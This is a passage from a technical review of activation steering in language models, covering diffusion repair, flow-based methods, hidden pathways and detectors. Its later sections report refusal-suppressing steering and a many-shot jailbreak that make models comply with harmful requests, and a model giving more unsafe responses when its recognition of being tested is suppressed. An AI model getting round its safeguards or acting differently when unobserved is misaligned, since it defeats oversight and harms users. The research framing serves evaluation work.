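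The repair doesn't rule out every alternative to the off-manifold account, though. If activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, denoising multiplies the steering vector by a fixed matrix that shrinks its components in directions where activations vary little. The repaired method is then ordinary addition with a different vector, plus some noise. The gain could come from a better direction, as it did for the trained vectors of Xu and colleagues, or from losing a small sensitive component like the one Azizi and colleagues removed by hand. A simple control would be to apply that matrix to the vector without a diffusion model. If this worked as well, neither curves nor clusters would matter here. A second control would be to rescale the steered activation to its length before steering, because the repair probably also undoes most of the change in length.

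*Learned activation priors for steering GPT-2 small*, an unreviewed study on Hugging Face, controls more strictly for weaker steering. Its baseline is a hard clamp, which sets the activation's projection on the steering direction to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. One of its learned models changes the activation while keeping that projection fixed, so it can't improve results by undoing the steering. This model recovered 77% of the damage in one test, but its text loss was still 0.006 higher than with the clamp alone (95% interval 0.002 to 0.011). None of the other learned models beat the clamp either.

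The study suggests that some of the benefit of denoising comes from weakening the steering. However, the clamp raised the loss by only 0.003 to 0.054, so there was little damage to repair. Luo and colleagues found their gains at steering strengths that badly damage the text. The learned models were also small, with 16 to 60 million parameters.

In a protein language model, by contrast, the same denoising repair strengthened steering. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, steered the 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2, whose tokens are amino acids, towards higher or lower hydrophobicity, charge and instability. Without denoising, steering up and steering down gave nearly the same result except at the highest strength. With denoising, the two separated clearly on all three properties at most strengths. Restoring the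 activations' length can't explain the improvement, because every steered activation was rescaled to its original length.

The repair also shifted the properties when there was no steering, so Hinjos and Urcelay had to subtract that shift. Repaired activations looked typical when scored with the same diffusion model that had repaired them. But when the researchers fed the finished sequences back into ESM-2, the resulting activations were no more typical than those from unrepaired steering. They attribute this to the generation procedure, which rewrote a tenth of the sequence in each of 30 rounds.

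The diffusion model also treats each token alone, so it accepts any activation that would be natural somewhere in web text, even if it doesn't suit the current sentence. Gupta and colleagues found that context moves weekday activations by about the distance between neighbouring days, so a repair that ignores context could change which day an activation represents. The noise is also independent at each token. If ten tokens all encode that a text is in French along a direction of small spread, ten separate repairs may leave them inconsistent. The 5% rise in perplexity includes such effects for natural activations in texts of up to 128 tokens. A model of several tokens at once would show how much these effects matter for steered activations.

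### Putting the concept into the flow

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, replace the steering vector with a written description such as "Be helpful". Their network learns which activations go with which descriptions, from about 270,000 labelled examples. To edit an activation $a$, they run the flow part of the way towards noise under a description of the source and then forwards under a description of the target:

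$$\hat a = F^{\tau\to1}\big(F^{1\to\tau}(a;\,c_{\text{source}});\; c_{\text{target}}\big), \qquad \tau = 1-\lambda$$

Time runs in the opposite direction here, from noise at 0 to activations at 1, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the edit. The method adds no fresh noise, and with the same description on both sides, an exact solution would return the original activation. It therefore avoids the information loss in Luo and colleagues' repair.

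UniSteer had the highest persona scores in all three language models that Shi and colleagues tested. But they averaged only over answers with a coherence score above 40 out of 100, so a method that often produced nonsense would not have its score lowered for it. And because the description does the steering, the experiment can't show whether staying near natural activations is what helps.

### Learning the movement from the text

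Flow-based activation steering, or FLAS, gives up the model of natural activations altogether. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a network $v_\theta$ that takes the current activation, a time and a written concept $c$, and outputs a direction of movement. Steering takes three steps, numbered $k = 0, 1, 2$, and each step updates the activation:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h + \delta\, v_\theta(h,\, k\delta,\, c), \qquad \delta = T/3$$

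The total time $T$ acts as the steering strength. If $v_\theta$ always gave the same vector, steering would be ordinary addition of that vector with strength $T$. Training rewards the network for making the language model more likely to produce sample texts that express the concept, with a small penalty when different concepts get similar directions. Nothing in the training rewards keeping steered activations near natural ones.

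Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on AxBench with 100 concepts that were not in its training data. The table gives the benchmark's combined score, out of 2.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| Telling the model about the concept in the prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, a network that writes a steering vector for each concept | 0.608 | 0.934 |

The lead over prompting is large on the smaller model but 0.022 on the larger one. Jin and colleagues' check on the smaller model found that an average over 100 concepts can differ from the true average by 0.038, which is more than that 0.022 lead. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers and were probably measured on different concepts, since AxBench's list of held-out concepts isn't public.

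The judge doesn't check facts either. When steered toward the concept "numerical references" and asked why city dwellers can't see the stars, the model answered that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky and attributed the claim to a US government agency. This answer scored 1.2, while the unsteered answer scored 0 because it contained no numerical references.

FLAS learned curved paths. Paths for different concepts start in a similar direction, then bend and separate. The displacements at different tokens of a text also differ widely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29. Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires curved movement in several steps, citing scores on the smaller model of 0.837 with one step, 1.015 with three, and 1.020 with ten.

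The language model receives only the last point of the path, so a straight jump to that point would produce the same text. Three steps do better than one because they find a better endpoint. Each step runs the network again on its own output, which in effect makes it three times as deep, and this added depth may explain the improvement. Jin and colleagues tried networks with two and three blocks and found that the extra blocks didn't help, but they always used three steps. Running a three-block network for a single step would test this explanation. Measuring how far the endpoints lie from natural activations would show whether training on text alone leads back to the manifold.

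FLAS takes much less compute than repairing activations by diffusion. It makes generation about 1.5 times slower on the smaller model and 1.4 times slower on the larger one.

### Correcting attention heads during reasoning

A model that solves a maths problem on one attempt often fails on another. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (ICML 2026), Li, Guruprasad and colleagues try to catch failing attempts midway. They steer the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, only when a head's output starts to resemble those from wrong solutions.

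For each training problem they sample correct and incorrect solutions from the model and subtract the average head output in the correct ones from that in the incorrect ones. The few directions along which these differences are largest, the rows of a matrix $B$, span an "error subspace". If $a$ is the head's current output and $\mu_c$ its average over correct solutions, the distance score is

$$d = \|B(a-\mu_c)\|^2.$$

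When $d$ exceeds a threshold, the method removes a share $\alpha$ of the deviation within the subspace:

$$\tilde a = a - \alpha\,B^\top B\,(a-\mu_c)$$

At $\alpha=1$, the output matches the average correct solution along the error directions and is unchanged in all other directions. The threshold is a percentile of $d$ over the tokens of correct solutions, so some correct steps trigger the correction by design. At the 95th percentile, for example, one in 20 of these tokens would trigger it.

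The "manifold" here is a flat subspace that describes errors. The correction is also a different kind of operation from denoising, because it moves an activation from one natural region towards another. The model wrote the incorrect solutions without steering, so their activations are already natural by the usual measures. Whether the correction succeeds is therefore only weak evidence for or against the off-manifold account.

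The table gives accuracy in per cent. The best rival is the highest-scoring of two fixed steering methods (one of them Angular Steering) and a decoding method that contrasts a large model with a small one.

| Benchmark (problems) | Llama 3.1 8B: unsteered | Best rival | Corrected | Gemma 4 E4B: unsteered | Best rival | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 47.8 | 50.6 | 53.0 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
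| GSM8K, school maths (1,319) | 86.0 | 85.8 | 86.7 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| HumanEval, programming (164) | 56.1 | 59.1 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 51.8 | 60.4 |
| MBPP, programming (427) | 56.2 | 55.5 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 60.4 |

The corrected model beat the unsteered one in all eight comparisons, but by small margins. It solved seven more problems on HumanEval, and in Gemma it beat the best rival method on MATH-500 by one problem. For Gemma, the 95% intervals of the corrected and unsteered models overlap on every benchmark. All methods answered the same problems, so a paired test would be more sensitive than comparing intervals.

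The reported gain of 5.2 points for Llama on MATH-500 is the best result among the six settings that Li and colleagues tried on that benchmark. Two settings reached it, both with $\alpha=1$. The other four scored between 49.2% and 50.2%, a gain of 1.4 to 2.4 points. The figures for the competing methods also come from their best settings, and those methods were far more sensitive to the choice. Angular Steering ranged from 20.6% to 50.6% depending on the angle, while the corrected model never scored below the unsteered one. The correction can do less damage because it changes only one to three heads, and only some of the time.

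## Whether unnatural activations distort results

In Luo and colleagues' tests, repairing steered activations made strongly steered text more fluent, so unnatural activations probably do some harm. But an unnatural activation may not affect the later layers, or may affect them in a way that doesn't matter for the experimenter's purpose.

### Activations that no prompt can produce

A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts of each length. One could therefore number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting with the shortest, which means the set of prompts is countable. The points of an activation space are not countable, so prompts reach almost none of them, and the function from prompts to activations is not surjective.

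This alone doesn't show that steering lands on an unreachable point. A steering vector comes from the model's own activations, and it might carry one prompt's activation exactly onto another's. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves three results that rule this out, except with probability zero:

- Adding a random vector to the activation for one prompt never gives the activation for any prompt.
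- The same holds for a difference of means computed from at least two prompts per group.
- If an experimenter designs a vector to force a match at one token, the match fails at the next token.

The three proofs share one idea. Let $h$ be the activation before steering, $h'$ the activation for some other prompt and $v$ the steering vector. All three depend on the model's weights $\Theta$, and the activations match when

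$$g(\Theta) = \|h'(\Theta) - h(\Theta) - v(\Theta)\|^2$$

is zero. If the network uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, $g$ is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. One setting of the weights with $g > 0$ is therefore enough, and the paper constructs such settings by hand. Considering every prompt at once changes nothing, because a countable sum of zeros is zero.

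The proofs assume that training starts from random weights and takes finitely many steps. For difference-of-means vectors, they also assume that the contrast prompts differ in length and that no position holds the same token throughout a group. Prompts in a chat format break the last condition, since they all open with the same markers. This probably doesn't matter, because the conditions only rule out the case where the steering vector happens to equal the difference between two particular activations. A larger gap is that the theorems don't cover rounding. In a quantised model, which stores numbers at low precision, two activations could match by chance.

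The experiments used three instruction-tuned models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusals and one that produced an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. The first test used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones, for all models and prompts. This failure was almost guaranteed, because the first position has only one natural activation for each token in the vocabulary.

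The researchers then took the closest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match. This usually gave back the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

The second test used longer prompts that began with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. With 32 or more examples, Llama often stopped refusing, as it does under steering. But adding examples moved its activations farther from the steered ones. Even when Llama copied a steered answer word for word on instruction, it didn't reproduce the steered activations. These results don't prove that no prompt can produce those activations, since the researchers could try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

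### Why exact reachability can't rank methods

The paper doesn't discuss curved paths. Its counting argument applies to them too, though this is an inference rather than a published result. A curve contains uncountably many points and prompts reach only countably many, so a generic point on a fitted weekday curve is as unreachable as one on a straight line. Centroids and activations repaired by a diffusion model also almost never equal a natural activation. Even adding a vector of length 0.000001 fails the test. An intervention passes only if it copies an entire natural activation, and then only at that token.

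Unreachable points can still be very close to reachable ones. For example, because fractions are countable, a number chosen at random is almost surely not a fraction, but there are always fractions as close to it as one likes. Good steering could differ from bad steering in how close the steered activations come to natural ones, but the paper leaves that question to future work.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

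Closeness to natural activations may not be the right question either. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three common interventions: adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace between prompts. All three shifted the distribution of activations, as measured by earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other.

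Even an intervention that uses only natural values can create an unnatural combination. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first entry of $(r, 0)$ and the second entry of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence $\delta$ harmless when it doesn't change the output of the later layers, so that $\psi(h+\delta) = \psi(h)$, where $h$ is the activation and $\psi$ is everything the model computes after the intervention. They call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural activations but affects the output under the intervention.

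They illustrate the harmful kind with a small network that turns out to show both. It has four inputs and three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned}u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)\\ u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)\\ u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)\end{aligned}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers A if $u_1+u_2+u_3$ is positive and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural activations, and the steering vector is the difference between the two answers' average activations, $(0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0,\, -0.5)$.

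| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering changes both B answers to A. The first steered activation produces A entirely through $u_3$, which no natural activation switches on. The second puts the hidden units in the same state as the natural activation (1, 0, 1, 0), so its divergence is harmless to later computation.

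Both steered activations lie 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so distance doesn't distinguish them. Distance can also overstate the distortion, since adding $(2, 0, 5, -3)$ to any activation leaves all three hidden units unchanged, although this vector is seven times as long as the steering vector.

A centroid can also be unnatural. In this network, the average of the two A activations is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which switches on no hidden unit, so the network answers B. Grant and colleagues point out that projecting a steered activation onto the region between the natural A activations removes the effect of $u_3$. Here, the projection sends both steered activations to that average, so it undoes both the harmless success and the harmful one.

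Unnatural activations can cause harm that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a number $c$ that represents the context. The scores are now $u_1+u_2+0.5u_3$ for A, a constant 0.25 for B and $u_3 + c - 1$ for C, with ties between A and B going to A. For natural activations, C wins only if $c$ exceeds a threshold of at least 1.25. For the first steered activation, the threshold is 0.75. In tests with $c$ below 0.75, the steering would appear to work perfectly.

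### A training penalty for divergence

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train an intervention. If $\hat h$ is the activation after the intervention and $\bar h$ is the average of natural activations that carry the intended values, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{behaviour}} + \epsilon\left[\tfrac12\|\hat h - \bar h\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, \bar h)\right].$$

They tried the penalty on distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses supervision to find the subspaces to swap. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small $\epsilon$ reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the accuracy of the intervention. On an artificial task with ten classes, they trained with only a version of the penalty, applied just to the subspaces that carry the variables. The distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary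 training.

The penalty shrinks all divergence, including the harmless kind, and Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The penalty also needs labels to choose which activations to average. The average can be a poor target. In the small network, an intervention that fully satisfied the penalty would land on $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ and produce the answer B.

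### The dispute over illusory subspaces

Concern about hidden pathways predates this work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention on a single direction can seem to locate a feature that isn't there. Their construction combines two perpendicular directions of length one. Activations differ between two prompts along $d$, but the later layers ignore it. Along $s$ the activations don't differ, but a change would affect the output. The misleading direction is $v = (d+s)/\sqrt2$. Copying the component along $v$ from prompt A to prompt B changes B's activation by

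$$\big((a_A - a_B)\cdot v\big)\,v = \tfrac12\big((a_A-a_B)\cdot d\big)\,(d+s).$$

If the two activations differ by 4 along $d$, the copy moves B's activation by 2 along $s$, even though the two activations don't differ along $s$. The output then changes as if $v$ carried the feature.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in feed-forward blocks on two tasks, identifying the indirect object of a sentence and recalling facts. The output matrix of these blocks discards many directions, so there are plenty of candidates for $d$. The same argument explains why a small edit to a layer's weights can change a fact the model recalls, even if that layer doesn't store the fact. They thought the problem was less likely in subspaces of the residual stream, where most steering takes place.

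Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their interventions.

This construction is less of a problem for difference-of-means steering than for trained vectors. The difference between the two group averages has no component along $s$, but training can add one. The small network shows that a difference of means can still switch on an unused unit through a different mechanism.

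*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a different reason to distrust trained directions. Copying a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than copying the entire activation. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, on film reviews, copying along one trained direction just before the output had 3.0 times the effect of copying the entire activation, so the rest would have contributed roughly −2.0 times that effect.

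Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from one that rewards any larger effect to one that targets the effect of the whole. This makes a hidden pathway an unlikely explanation close to the output. So a trained steering vector with a stronger effect than a difference of means may be better for control without being better evidence of how the model represents the concept.

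### Looking downstream for the hidden pathway

Liu and Chen also used the artificial pathways they had planted in four models, with up to 7 billion parameters, to test ways of detecting harmful divergence. They switched the pathways off to see which of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on them.

Their detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, checks the later layers instead of the activation that the experimenter changed. It first records the normal range of each later feed-forward unit on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. Then it repeats the intervention while holding every unit within its range. If $m$ is the logit difference between the two possible answers, the score is

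$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(m)\,(m - m_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median of } |m| \text{ on natural prompts}}.$$

For example, if $m$ falls from 5 to 1 under the restriction and the typical natural value is 4, the score is 1. In the small network above, holding $u_3$ at its natural value of zero would remove the first steered activation's answer A but not the second's.

The table covers successful interventions on the he-or-she pronoun task. Each figure again measures how well a detector identifies interventions that depended on a pathway, and 0.5 is chance. In one design, the pathway pushes 64 existing units beyond their usual range. In the other, it spreads over 128 units and keeps each within its usual range, so only the combination is unusual. The last column adds an initial step that projects the later layers' activity onto a flat space fitted to nearby natural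 examples.

| Model | Units pushed out of range: distance | Units pushed out of range: HPC | Units within range: distance | Units within range: HPC | Units within range: projection, then HPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

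Distance to the nearest natural activation again scores below chance in every row. Liu and Chen suggest that this is because a small, typical-looking change can tip the decision when a pathway favours the intended answer, while a genuine success often takes a larger move. Among all interventions, successful or not, distance did better than chance at identifying those that a pathway dominated, scoring 0.75 in GPT-2 for units pushed out of range. But it fails on the interventions that matter for interpretation, which are those where the answer came out right.

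HPC was designed to detect individual units leaving their range, and it does this well. It fails in some models when the pathway instead depends on an unusual combination of units, and in Qwen2.5 7B even the version with projection scores no better than chance. Liu and Chen treat this as an open problem.

The distortion was worse when the intervention was trained. When DAS was trained with the easily visible kinds of pathway present, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. On subject–verb agreement, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. Pathways planted after training also affected the trained directions once the experimenters exaggerated the swap by up to four times. In GPT-2, 56–77% of these directions' successes on the pronoun task then depended mainly on the easily visible kinds of pathway.

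In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in the later layers cut the share that depended on the pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the experimenters barred DAS from the directions that naturally carry the answer, the penalty didn't help much, and the remaining successes still depended almost entirely on the pathways.

Tests with planted pathways show what a detector can catch, but they don't measure how common such pathways are. Liu and Chen examined the same models without planted pathways and counted the steering successes in which out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. For difference-of-means steering at strengths up to 5, these made up at most 0.2% of successes in any model and task. This is the closest evidence here on ordinary steering. In a control with planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94%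 of the successes that depended on them when units left their range, but at most 2.6% when units stayed inside it.

The check also covers only one answer token. HPC restricts only feed-forward units at the last position, so it would miss pathways through attention. The one warning sign came from Qwen2.5 7B, where about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement relied on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism.

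### Steering for control and steering as evidence

A company that steers a chatbot towards politeness needs polite, coherent and useful answers to the prompts that users send. If it gets them, it doesn't matter whether the steering uses units that the model normally leaves idle. Divergence from natural activations can still be a useful warning. In Grant and colleagues' artificial task, interventions that diverged more during training did worse on classes left out of training, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Hidden sensitivity to context, as in the three-answer network, is a reason to test steering on many kinds of prompts rather than to require every activation to be natural.

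Getting the right output by steering along the weekday circle isn't enough to show that the model computes with the circle. If the steered activation switches on idle units, the experiment shows only what the network can do under intervention, not what it does with ordinary text. Liu and Chen note that whether this matters depends on the claim. A researcher who claims only that a subspace is sufficient to control an answer can accept activity outside the normal range.

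Safety tests often mix the two aims. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* reports how often models complied with 572 harmful requests, counting any reply without a standard refusal phrase as compliance. Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with 4% normally, 93% under a simple text-only attack and 99% under steering. A version trained to withstand attacks on its activations complied with 0%, 0% and 91%. For this version, steering would badly overstate the risk from the text attack, which matters if users can reach the model only through prompts. Steering would be the relevant test if attackers could download the weights.

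Tests that use steering to simulate a situation depend even more on natural activations. According to the same paper, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but the rate rose, to 8% in one trial, when steering suppressed signs that the model recognised the test. Because the steered model is a substitute for the model in real use, this figure is informative only if the steered activations resemble those in real use. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the increase comes from disturbing the activations alone.

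### Natural compared with which text?

Every measure of naturalness compares an activation with a sample of natural activations, so the result depends on the sample. Adding more text to the sample can only bring the nearest natural activation closer and widen the range of values that a unit takes. An activation that looks unnatural compared with a few thousand sentences from a template may be ordinary in code, poetry or Portuguese.

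A weakness of Liu and Chen's benchmark is that its hidden pathways are known to be inactive only on the prompts they checked. They built the pronoun prompts from 20 noun pairs, 20 locations and 12 verbs, and set each planted unit's threshold just above the highest value that the benchmark prompts produced. Half of the units respond to directions in which the prompts' activations vary a lot, so other text may well activate some of them.

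It is also unclear which texts belong in the sample. Language changes with the news, and some real users write prompts designed to break a model's safeguards. A prompt with 64 examples of harmful compliance is rare in ordinary text, but an attacker can type it, so the activations it produces are reachable by definition. A study of attacks needs to include such prompts, though a study of grammar can reasonably leave them out.

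When the reference set is a broad sample, such as the web text Luo and colleagues use for their repair, activations can count as natural even if they don't suit the current sentence. Grant and colleagues define divergence more narrowly, relative to the class that the intervention is meant to produce. A narrower reference set is stricter, but it leaves fewer examples for estimating a curved surface in thousands of dimensions.

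Another response is to define naturalness by what the later layers do rather than by where the activation lies. HPC takes roughly this approach and doesn't penalize changes that the later layers ignore. The objection still applies, though, because the normal ranges also come from a sample of prompts.

The choice of sample is easier to defend when it follows from the aim. If the aim is control, a sensible sample is the text that users will send, while a claim about a mechanism calls for text on which the model performs the behaviour in question. Experimenters can then measure how far natural activations from a second, unused set of such texts lie from those of the first. If steered activations lie no farther away, their distance is no reason to call them unnatural.
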